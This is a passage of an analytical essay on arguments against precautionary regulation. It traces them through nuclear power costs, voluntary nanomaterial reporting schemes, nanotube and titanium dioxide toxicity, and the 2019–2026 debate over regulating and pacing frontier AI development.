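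These problems affected every kind of power station but hit nuclear plants harder. In 1975 Time magazine reported that companies had cut or postponed about 65 per cent of their planned nuclear capacity and 40 per cent of their other planned capacity. If they had cut or postponed nuclear plants at the same rate as the others, 60 per cent of the planned nuclear capacity would have stayed on schedule instead of 35 per cent. Safety rules can account for at most this 25-point difference, unless they also made coal and gas plants harder to build. High interest rates also hurt reactors more, because reactors cost more and took longer to finish.

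The gap widened later. Reactors due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much, after inflation, as those finished in 1971, while the cost of coal plants roughly tripled. By 1983 companies had cancelled over 100 reactors, more than twice the number of coal plants they had cancelled. They still planned to complete 43,000 megawatts of coal plants from 1988 to 1991, but only 11,000 megawatts of nuclear plants. Beckmann was therefore right that American companies would turn to coal when they wanted a large new plant.

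Companies usually gave several reasons for cancelling reactors. According to Power Magazine, Virginia's electricity company blamed labour problems, environmentalists and tighter federal controls when it dropped two reactors at Surry in 1977, but demand had also fallen. An Ohio group that abandoned four reactors in 1980 cited weaker demand than expected, as well as political and regulatory uncertainty after Three Mile Island, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The day four nuclear plants weren't built*.

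### Whether safety rules made reactors expensive

Most of the early deferrals came before Three Mile Island, but regulators were already tightening their rules in the early 1970s, so precaution may still have contributed. Makarin and colleagues write that this raised costs because regulators often changed the requirements during construction, and builders had to redo finished work. Each delay also added interest on the money already spent.

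Construction costs in different countries give some idea of how much policy mattered. Lang calculated how much the cost of a kilowatt of capacity changed with each doubling of the total capacity that companies had started to build. The table shows this change for an early period, when costs were falling in most countries, and for a later one. The early period ended in the late 1960s in the United States and later in the other countries.

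| Country | Early period, per doubling of world capacity | Later period, per doubling of world capacity | Later period, per doubling of the country's own capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −23% | +94% | +102% |
| Germany | −28% | +82% | +62% |
| Japan | −35% | +56% | +35% |
| India | −7% | +54% | +8% |
| France | −34% | +28% | +10% |
| Canada | −27% | +23% | +20% |
| South Korea | none built | −33% | −12% |

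Costs rose most in the United States and Germany, where opposition to nuclear power was strong, but fell in South Korea, so rising costs are not inevitable. Costs also rose in France, where a state company built standard designs in large numbers and opponents had little power to stop it. South Korea started later, after costs had risen elsewhere, so its first reactors were expensive and had more room to become cheaper. Lang did not study the causes, and seven countries are too few to separate the effect of rules from the effects of wages, designs and experience.

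Comparing American states removes some of these differences. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that nuclear plants cost more to build in states whose politics favoured environmental protection, but coal plants did not. This suggests that local opposition raised the cost of nuclear plants. The finding also shows that opponents applied precaution to nuclear power but not to coal. Some leading environmentalists of the 1970s openly preferred coal, at least as a temporary fuel.

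In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that over half of the increase in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from expenses other than the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. They also found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. These findings do not settle how much regulation raised costs, because stricter rules can require more supervision.

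Nobody has produced a reliable estimate of how much of the American slowdown was due to precaution. Slower demand and expensive credit would have ended the boom anyway, but rules probably made the decline deeper and longer. Some of the money spent on complying with them also made reactors safer. The case against precaution is much stronger for Germany and Japan, where governments closed working reactors that their owners had already paid to build.

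### "Too cheap to meter"

Supporters of nuclear power made optimistic forecasts of their own. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Beckmann made a more modest claim, that nuclear power cost 50 to 80 per cent as much as power from its competitors. That may have been true of plants running in 1976, but it was a poor guide to the cost of those still under construction.

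In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country had just over 100 that year. Excessive caution, which people sometimes blame for the difference, can't explain all of it, because the forecast assumed that electricity demand would keep growing at its old pace of 7.1 per cent a year. At that rate, Americans would have used more than six times as much electricity in 2000 as in 1973, but they used only about twice as much. A thousand large reactors would have produced nearly double the electricity that the whole country generated in 2000 from all sources.

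## The claim that existing law and voluntary measures are enough, tested on nanotechnology

Nuclear power had its own statute and regulator before the first commercial reactor ran. Nanotechnology had neither, and in the early 2000s many of its supporters thought this was fine. They expected general safety law to cover most hazards, and scientists and companies to manage the rest. The British and American governments then asked companies to report voluntarily what they were making and what they knew about its dangers, so we can count how many did.

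### Grey goo and the call for a moratorium

At first the public heard mostly about machines that nobody had built. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that microscopic "assemblers" might one day build objects atom by atom. He warned that if assemblers could copy themselves, runaway ones might consume everything around them and leave only "grey goo". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, repeated the warning in *Wired* magazine in 2000. Michael Crichton based his thriller *Prey* (2002) on a similar idea, as Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* recounts.

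The ETC Group worried more about products already in shops. In July 2002 it called for "an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials", according to Kurzweil Library's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials* (2002). The main reason, according to its *Size Matters!* (2003), was that companies were selling sunscreens and cosmetics containing nanoparticles, but regulators did not test a nano-sized material if they had already approved the same substance in larger particles. Two recent studies had also found that carbon nanotubes, which are rolls of carbon a few nanometres wide, could damage the lungs of mice.

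Some replies to the ETC Group addressed a broader demand than it had made. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003) objected to halting all research and development. Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that the ETC Group did want to stop research on the molecular manufacturing Drexler had described. For other nanomaterials, the group's January 2003 proposal covered only commercial production.

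The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for an independent assessment of nanotechnology, which they published in July 2004. They found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They thought many nanotechnologies posed no new risk, because the tiny components are fixed inside a product. They were concerned about free particles and tubes that people might inhale. Nanotubes are shaped like asbestos fibres and might be similarly toxic, although early studies suggested that they don't easily get into the air as single fibres.

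The academies advised factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous until researchers knew more. They also wanted the government to prohibit using free nanoparticles to clean polluted groundwater. They recommended that it fund a research centre at £5 to £6 million a year for ten years, but the government did not create the centre.

### Reynolds and the biotechnology model

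Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, made the fullest case for self-regulation. It first appeared in November 2002 as a study for the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank. The think tank called demands for stricter nanotechnology laws a serious mistake, according to Silicon Semiconductor. UPI's *Nano research should study consequences* (2002) noted that Reynolds also sat on the board of the Foresight Institute, which studies and promotes nanotechnology.

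Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, rejected both a ban and complete freedom, and recommended modest regulation combined with professional self-regulation, on the model of genetic engineering. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend experiments that might create dangerous microbes, and the next year they met at Asilomar in California to write safety guidelines. The epidemics that critics had feared never came, and a large industry grew up. Reynolds therefore concluded that early safety concerns about nanotechnology were also "likely to be overblown".

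Reynolds argued that colleagues who share a sense of what is acceptable can notice misconduct that government inspectors would miss, because colleagues are in the laboratory every day and inspectors rarely visit. Reynolds also warned that harsh laws can backfire. American law on workplace toxins was so strict that officials found it too burdensome to apply, and by 1990 they had controlled only ten substances.

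But the biotechnology precedent was less voluntary than it sounds. It began with a moratorium that scientists generally observed, and the guidelines then became official rules for research funded by the National Institutes of Health. A laboratory that ignored them risked losing its grants. Most of the people at Asilomar were also researchers who published their work, whereas makers of nanomaterials had trade secrets to protect.

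Reynolds made his one checkable prediction at an EPA meeting, where he said serious regulatory issues arose only with "true Molecular Nanotechnology", meaning Drexler's machines, according to Foresight Institute's *Reynolds on EPA nanotech meeting*. More than 20 years later, nobody has built those machines, and regulators have spent that time on the simple particles and tubes that he thought raised no serious issues.

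### What existing law missed

The ETC Group was largely right about the gap in the law, which the European Environment Agency described in a 2013 volume of case studies. American chemicals law identified a substance by its molecular structure, regardless of particle size. Silver particles small enough to behave differently from ordinary silver therefore counted as silver, which was already on the approved list.

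Carbon nanotubes were easier to regulate because the EPA could treat them as new chemicals. For some types, it required companies to notify it before using them in a significant new way. But even with a new chemical, the EPA had to show that the substance might pose an unreasonable risk before it could order safety tests, and it often couldn't show this without the tests.

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, required companies to submit data on a substance before selling it, but did not specify when a nano-sized material counted as a separate substance. One group of nanotube makers prepared to register nanotubes as new substances, while another, which included Arkema and Bayer, treated them as ordinary graphite.

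### The British reporting scheme

Britain's environment department gave a lack of evidence as a reason to start with a voluntary scheme. It said too little was known to judge whether existing controls covered the risks or what further measures might be necessary (Defra, 2009). It had sent its proposal to more than 120 interested parties and received 37 replies.

The Royal Society wrote in 2006 that the two academies broadly supported the plan, provided it did not delay the research they had called for on health and environmental effects. Others liked the scheme because it was voluntary. In Science Media Centre's *scientists respond to DEFRA's nanotechnology voluntary reporting scheme*, the physicist Gabriel Aeppli welcomed a design that would not deter innovation with paperwork. Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme* quoted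 the minister responsible, Lord Rooker, as calling it "critical" that as many organisations as possible join.

DEFRA's Voluntary Reporting Scheme opened in September 2006 and ran for two years. *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008) reports that by May 2008 the scheme had received nine submissions, seven from companies and two from universities, with none in the latest quarter. The next quarterly report counted 11, according to *Voluntary Reporting Schemes and Nanotechnology* (CSEP Library, 2009), and the final total was 13. Nearly three times as many people and organisations had commented on the scheme as took part in it. The government never introduced a compulsory version.

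### The American stewardship programme

The EPA tried harder to recruit companies, contacting more than 150 of them individually, along with 11 trade associations, and promoting its programme at over 30 meetings. The basic part, which opened in January 2008, asked companies to send information they already had. A second part asked them to help pay for new safety tests.

EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) says that by December 2008, 29 companies and associations had reported 123 materials, and four small companies had agreed to the testing. The final number of participants was 31. Large companies took part, including BASF, Dow, DuPont and General Electric, but about half of the materials came from one firm, Strem Chemicals, which mainly supplies research laboratories. Very few submissions contained studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in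 the environment, which was the information the agency most lacked.

To find out what was missing, EPA staff compared the submissions with an online catalogue of nanomaterials and a list of consumer products. They identified 91 chemicals that companies were probably selling in nano-sized form, of which participants had reported only 28. Because one chemical can come in many sizes and shapes, the gap was larger for individual materials. Participants had reported only about 10 per cent of those likely to be on sale.

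That percentage is probably too high as a measure of how many firms ignored the request. The catalogue included foreign suppliers, and the product list relied on manufacturers' own claims. Both also contained cosmetics and other goods outside the agency's chemicals law. But even if half of the missing materials should not have been counted, companies would still have failed to report more than 80 per cent of the materials that remained.

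The EPA nevertheless called the programme a success, with some justification. Within a year officials had learned which materials were in use and how companies handled them. They had also found several firms that existing law already required to notify the agency about their nanotubes or fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules). This helped the agency enforce the law, but it also showed that these firms had not been following it. The agency concluded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

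Companies had little to gain by taking part and lost nothing by staying silent. Reporting took staff time and could reveal plans to competitors, and a worrying test result could lead to restrictions or lawsuits. Some companies may also have had no safety data to send, in which case a better-designed form would not have helped.

### The compulsory rules that followed

The poor response led other governments to make reporting mandatory. California demanded information from nanotube makers. France required companies to declare every year any nano-sized substance they made, imported or distributed in amounts of at least 100 grams. In the first year, 2013, it received more than 3,000 declarations. Comparing that figure with Britain's 13 submissions exaggerates the difference, because several firms in a supply chain could declare the same material, and much of the tonnage was carbon black and silica,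 which industry had used for decades. Still, mandatory reporting clearly produced far more information than voluntary reporting.

The European Union required cosmetics makers to assess the safety of nanomaterials and, from 2013, to put the word "nano" after such ingredients on the label. From 2020 it also required separate data under REACH for nano-sized forms of a substance, which closed most of the gap that the ETC Group had complained about in 2003.

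In the United States, the EPA said in its 2009 report that it would consider compulsory reporting, but it did not complete the rule until 2017. Companies then had to make a one-time report of what they knew about the production, exposure and hazards of their nano-sized materials, but they did not have to run new tests. The EPA took eight years to act on a result that was clear within one year, and the voluntary trial may have added to the delay by giving officials a reason to wait.

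Andrew Maynard, who advised a Washington research project on nanotechnology's risks, argues in an article co-written for The Conversation that governments and companies handled the technology well by bringing in outside experts and critics early. The article credits this with producing shared technical standards and international cooperation on safety. But in 2008, according to a press release on Science 2.0, Maynard was one of the scientists who questioned whether governments and industry were learning from past mistakes with chemicals. The early consultation may well have helped to avoid a public backlash like the one against GM crops, but avoiding a backlash is not the same as finding out which materials were dangerous.

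### Carbon nanotubes and asbestos

The academies' comparison with asbestos soon gained support. Long asbestos fibres are dangerous partly because immune cells cannot swallow them, so the fibres stay in the body and cause inflammation that can lead to cancer. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected four kinds of multi-walled nanotube (carbon tubes nested inside one another) into the abdomens of mice. The lining of the abdomen resembles the lining around the lungs, where asbestos causes mesothelioma, a usually fatal cancer. Within a week, the long nanotubes, but not the short ones, had caused the same kind of inflammation and scarring as long asbestos fibres.

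Injection skips the nose and airways, which normally stop many particles, and a week is too short for cancer to develop. Later experiments dealt with both problems. In 2009 scientists at BASF had rats breathe multi-walled nanotubes for 90 days and found lung inflammation that increased with the dose. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified MWCNT-7, a long, rigid nanotube, as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". It judged the evidence on other nanotubes too weak to classify them. In 2016 Japanese researchers reported lung tumours in rats that had inhaled MWCNT-7 for two years.

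No study has shown that nanotubes have caused cancer in people, but this is weak evidence of safety. Few people have worked with them, and mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure to asbestos. A worker who first handled nanotubes in 2005 might not fall ill until the 2030s or later.

The experiments also count against the broadest form of the ETC Group's proposal, a moratorium on all new nanomaterials. Short or tangled nanotubes caused little of this damage, so a manufacturer may be able to avoid the hazard by choosing a different shape. A moratorium would have stopped these safer materials too. Compulsory testing of each material would have shown which were safer, but the American programme had made testing voluntary.

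### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paint, sunscreen and toothpaste, has been harder to judge. Food companies used it for decades to whiten sweets and sauces. Up to half of the particles in the food-grade powder, known as E171, can be smaller than 100 nanometres, so it is only partly a nanomaterial.

France suspended the use of titanium dioxide (E171) in food from 2020. In May 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe, because it could not rule out damage to DNA and therefore could not set a safe daily amount. The EU banned E171 in food in January 2022, and the ban took full effect that August. Food regulators in Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand reviewed much of the same evidence and continued to allow the additive. They gave less weight to experiments that used much finer particles than people eat,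 or that dispersed the particles in ways that don't happen in food. In 2023 an expert committee of the WHO and the UN's food agency also saw no need for a limit on daily intake.

The regulators disagreed mainly about who should bear the burden of proof. European law requires positive evidence that an additive is safe, so unresolved doubt was enough for a ban. The case is undecided by Hansen and Tickner's definition, because nobody has shown either that the additive harmed people who ate it or that it is harmless. Consumers probably lost little from the ban, because the additive only changes a food's appearance.

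In a separate dispute, manufacturers and industrial users of titanium dioxide sued over the European Commission's 2019 decision to classify certain powders of it as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. The Commission had relied largely on tumours in heavily exposed rats. In November 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification. It found that the EU's scientific committee had misjudged how full of particles the rats' lungs had been, because the committee used the density of solid particles even though the powder forms looser clumps that take up more space. If the lungs were overloaded, the tumours might be weak evidence of a cancer risk at ordinary exposure.

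France and the Commission appealed, but in August 2025 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment because the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account. The rulings did not affect the food ban, which rests on different evidence and a different law. They also did not establish that inhaling the powder is safe, so the classification is not a proven false alarm. But the case does support one complaint of precaution's opponents, that regulators can restrict a product based on a faulty assessment and take years to correct it.

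### The trillion-dollar forecast

Much of the reluctance to regulate came from the expected size of the industry. In 2001 Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation forecast that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion a year within 10 to 15 years, including about $340 billion for materials, $300 billion for electronics and $180 billion for medicines. Lux Research, a consultancy, later forecast $2.6 trillion by 2014. That would have been 15 per cent of global manufacturing output. The press release on Science 2.0 wrongly gives it as 15 per cent of total global output, which was already over $40 trillion in 2004.

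Whether the trillion-dollar forecast came true depends on what is counted. Lux reported that sales of "nano-enabled" products passed $1 trillion in 2013, within the forecast period. That figure includes the full price of any product containing nanotechnology, so a $30,000 car with $50 worth of nano-sized particles in its paint would add $30,000. Another firm, BCC Research, counted mainly the nanomaterials, tools and devices themselves, and put the world market in 2014 at about $26 billion, roughly a fortieth of the forecast.

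The ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) used the same trillion-dollar forecast to argue for controls, and one of the group's managers predicted that by 2015 whoever controlled nanotechnology would be "the ruling force in the world economy". Nothing like that happened. Both promoters and critics had reasons to make the technology sound hugely important.

BCC's figure is more useful than Lux's for judging what a moratorium would have cost, though it is still only a rough guide. The ETC Group wanted to stop commercial production of new nanomaterials, and most of the value Lux counted came from goods that companies could have sold without them. But a cheap ingredient can be worth much more to its users than they pay for it, as a catalyst often is. No government imposed a moratorium, so nobody has been able to measure the lost benefit directly.

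### The inspectors that nuclear companies hired

Self-regulation has worked better in other industries, including American nuclear power. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that ran a reactor joined. Joseph Rees describes its methods in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could close all their plants.

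INPO sends teams of inspectors, some borrowed from other companies, to each plant about every two years to watch people at work and grade the plant. The grades are confidential, but INPO's president announced them to the assembled chief executives once a year, which embarrassed companies with bad grades in front of their peers. A bad grade could also raise a company's insurance premiums. INPO collects reports of faults and sends warnings to every operator, which nobody had done after the valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977.

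Safety improved considerably. The average American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by 2000. The improvement can't all be credited to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in the same period, and no comparable group of reactors went without INPO's inspections.

Peach Bottom, one of the two plants in Rasmussen's study, shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO's inspectors had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the two top executives left. Both INPO and the commission also failed to notice corrosion that developed over years at Davis-Besse. In 2002 workers there found that acid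 had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner layer of metal.

The nanotechnology schemes had almost none of INPO's advantages. They relied on what companies chose to report, with no inspectors to check it, and a company that refused to take part faced neither higher insurance premiums nor disapproval from its peers. Nuclear operators could share their mistakes because they were few, ran similar reactors and mostly did not compete for customers. Makers of nanomaterials were numerous and varied, often competed with one another, and had suffered no disaster of their own to convince them that one careless firm could ruin them all. Above all, a nuclear company that ignored INPO still had to answer to a regulator that could close its plant, whereas the British government let its nanotechnology scheme expire when companies ignored it.

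## The same claims in debates about AI regulation

ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (February 2019), by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, made some version of all six claims about artificial intelligence. It opposed 11 policies, including permits for driverless lorries, bans on the use of facial recognition by government agencies, and a National Algorithms Safety Board that would review important programs before companies used them. It argued that governments should assume that most new technologies bring benefits and pose modest, reversible risks, and should deal with specific problems if they occur.

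They made an exception for nuclear power, where they thought precaution "makes sense" because a mistake could be catastrophic, but denied that AI belonged in the same class. Most of the AI they described recognised faces, drove vehicles or assessed loans. Others have since made the same claims about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), where people disagree about whether a mistake could be catastrophic.

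### Who made each claim, and when

In June 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) published *Why AI Will Save the World*. He dismissed the fear that software will come to life and kill people as something from films, and argued that criminal law already covers most of the harm people might do with AI. In October he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which names the precautionary principle as an enemy.

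The next big dispute was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans, and allowed the state to sue them if violations caused serious harm. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, objected in a letter that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrated ones. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In February 2025, US Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

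By contrast, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading developer Anthropic, argued on 12 September 2026 that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. By the next day President Trump had played down the need for a slowdown, Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. They report that David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, had done the same.

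| Claim | Castro and McLaughlin, 2019 | A later version |
|---|---|---|
| Most alarms are false | Fears about radio chips in passports never came true | Andreessen, June 2023: every important new technology has set off a "moral panic" |
| No harm has been shown | Governments should wait for specific problems to occur | Lofgren, August 2024: SB 1047 concentrates on hypothetical risks |
| An accident is too unlikely to matter | They quote a computer scientist who gives a robot takeover "no chance" | Trump, September 2026: "negative forces" are raising "things that won't happen" |
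| Rules will ruin the industry or drive it away | The cost of proving safety would keep out startups | OpenAI, August 2024: engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California |
| Delay costs lives | Slow approval of GM crops cost thousands of lives in Africa | Andreessen, October 2023: "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" |
| Existing law is enough | Courts, markets and existing agencies can usually manage the risks | Sacks, September 2026: product liability and market pressure already discipline developers |

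Some of the supporting examples are weaker than they look. Campaigners warned in 2005 that radio chips would turn American passports into "terrorist beacons", and Castro and McLaughlin count this as a false alarm. But after the objections, the State Department added shielding to the cover and a lock that prevents the chip from being read until an official scans a printed page. These precautions may be part of the reason the harm did not occur. Andreessen's list of technologies that he says caused needless panic includes the car, which now kills more than a million people a year, and omits leaded petrol and CFCs.

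The claim that an accident is too unlikely to matter has become vaguer since the nuclear debate. Rasmussen's team estimated how often reactor cores would melt, and decades of operation have partly tested that estimate. Neither Trump nor the scientist in the 2019 paper gave a number, so only the disaster itself could prove them wrong.

Sacks's argument about liability is more specific. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, writes that Europe has already made the same choice, because from 9 December 2026 EU law makes software companies liable for defective products without proof of negligence. But the EU's AI Act also imposes duties on developers in advance. Amodei, too, wants both liability and advance duties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him opposing any weakening of liability but denying that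 it can ensure safety alone.

Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees because "the incentives do not line up". One reason is that a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $500 billion runs a one in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion, so it has a twentieth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. Nuclear power raised the same problem in 1957, when Congress limited total payments for a reactor accident to $560 million, although Brookhaven's worst-case estimate that year was $7 billion.

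### Hirschman's three forms of argument

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman examined two centuries of attacks on the French Revolution, on votes for working men and on the welfare state, and found three recurring arguments against reform. Opponents argue that a reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want (perversity), achieve nothing (futility), or endanger something society has already gained (jeopardy).

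Beckmann made an older version of the perversity argument when he said that restricting nuclear reactors to save lives would cause more deaths from coal. The claim that slowing AI will lead to more deaths has the same form, as does Newsom's warning in his veto message that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones became dangerous.

American makers of CFCs made a futility argument in the 1980s, saying that controls in the United States alone would do little for the ozone layer because factories elsewhere would go on producing. Sacks's claim that liability already disciplines developers is a milder version of this argument, since it implies that a new rule would add nothing useful.

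The German consultants who forecast huge job losses from REACH were making a jeopardy argument, because they saw a threat to an existing industry and the prosperity that came with it. OpenAI made this argument about AI in its letter about California, as did Vance in his Paris speech.

The other three claims don't fit the scheme because they dispute the danger. They hold that most alarms are false, that nobody has shown harm, or that an accident is too unlikely to matter. People who argue by perversity, futility or jeopardy can accept that a danger exists and still object to the remedy, so new evidence of danger would answer the other three claims but not theirs.

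Hirschman also noticed that these forms of argument conflict with one another. An opponent of SB 1047, for example, could not consistently argue both that the bill would leave companies' behaviour unchanged and that it would drive them out of California.

An argument that fits the scheme may still be true, because the scheme sorts arguments without testing them. Beckmann and the German consultants both used familiar forms of argument, and later events in Germany supported Beckmann's argument but not the consultants' forecast. Reforms do sometimes backfire, and someone who predicts it may be right no matter how often others have said the same thing.

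### The charge of regulatory capture

Producers led the opposition to rules in the earlier disputes, but several leading AI developers are now asking for them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published on 30 November, proposes principles for legislation. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen 2026), these include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next. Amodei also suggested that the government have authority to block training or releases. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. Their proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as the Wingspread statement did, although OpenAI had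 opposed SB 1047 two years before.

AI companies' requests for limits on their own products have only partial precedents. Biologists asked for a pause in their own experiments in 1974, but most of them were not selling anything. DuPont agreed to stop making CFCs, but only after 14 years of resistance. Opponents of AI rules therefore have the unusual problem of explaining why companies would ask for such limits, and many respond by attacking the companies' motives.

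In 2023, Andreessen applied the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists" to the debate about AI regulation. Some American Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked the bans because they sold alcohol illegally on Sundays. Andreessen called people who sincerely fear AI "Baptists" and those who exploit the fear "Bootleggers" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). His bootleggers were AI executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. Vance made a similar point in Paris when he advised governments to ask who benefits when a large established company requests safety rules. Sacks called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture".

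Strictly, regulatory capture means an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks and others use the term for several complaints, some stronger than others.

One complaint is that compliance costs favor large companies. Sacks wrote that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses build. The reasoning is sound. A company with $20 billion in revenue can easily afford a $20 million audit, while one with $20 million in revenue cannot. REACH seems to have had a similar effect, since small firms lost more substances under it than large ones. But a law can avoid much of this by exempting small developers, as SB 1047 did with its $100 million threshold. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone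 can download and modify. Legislators would have to choose between exempting these models and imposing the cost on their developers.

Critics also object to who would do the inspecting. Amodei's September plan would give outside evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, and named METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, as a suitable choice. Sacks replied that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". In the Patriot Post column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson argues that people who invested in Anthropic also pay for much of the movement demanding AI rules. He says that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the column. The overlap is a good reason to want government-employed inspectors. It is weak evidence that the fears about AI were invented for commercial gain, because Jaan Tallinn, one of the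 investors Erickson names, was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed.

Erickson's historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which American routes and approved no new major carrier in 40 years. That is good evidence that an agency with power over who may compete can end up protecting established firms. But when Congress abolished the board's controls in 1978, it kept the separate agency that inspects aircraft for safety. The audits in Amodei's plan resemble those inspections, but the plan's power to block training could keep rivals out if officials used it selectively.

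Sacks's remaining complaint is that the companies want antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they want talks about safety to go ahead under other terms. The worry is legitimate, because rivals that agreed to improve their products more slowly could raise their profits as well as safety. But Sacks also objects to a law that would bind everyone. He says companies worried about superintelligence should simply "agree not to build it". A company that stopped alone would lose customers to those that carried on, which is why Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

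The evidence about Anthropic's motives is mixed. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that investors may not like spending billions on ever larger models, in which case a joint slowdown would also save money. But Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, long before founding Anthropic, and the company recently delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. Opponents have interests too. Andreessen and Sacks invest in technology companies, and Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers compete to buy. Huang had rejected a slowdown two days before Amodei's first essay, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

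A rule that a company wants for selfish reasons may still be a good one. DuPont stood to sell the replacements for CFCs, but the controls on CFCs still protected the ozone layer. Others who distrust the companies also reach a different conclusion from Sacks's. Karpf wants AI regulated but doesn't trust the industry to do it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. For them, the risk of capture is a reason for legislators to write the rules without the companies' help.

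### The argument from rivalry with China

Opponents of REACH worried that factories would move and that foreign firms would take their customers. Rivalry with China matters much more in the AI debate, because the feared loss is military and political as well as commercial. Castro and McLaughlin listed it last among their ten objections in 2019. By September 2026 it was Trump's main objection when reporters asked about a slowdown, and he said "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepted that AI needed some safety measures but said that losing the lead to China "would be a national security threat".

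The argument can take any of Hirschman's forms. An American slowdown is futile if China will build the same systems anyway, backfires if China would build them less safely, and endangers something the country already has if it costs the United States its lead. Trump added that winning would help to deal with the risks. That could be true if the leading country used its advantage to take more care. But if competition with China makes every delay too dangerous, the leading country can never use its lead to improve safety.

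The longer a country's lead, the longer it can delay without losing it. If the United States is six months ahead and China does not slow down, one 90-day halt would use up half the lead, and a second would use up the rest. Amodei's proposed waits would use up less, because developers could keep working with older models in the meantime. As Mowshowitz summarises his reply, the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions, and the government has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz supports three bills to do this, including one on chip security.

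People who disagree about pausing AI can share a fear of both China and AI. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants an immediate pause in research and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China were determined to race, he would want the United States to resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing.

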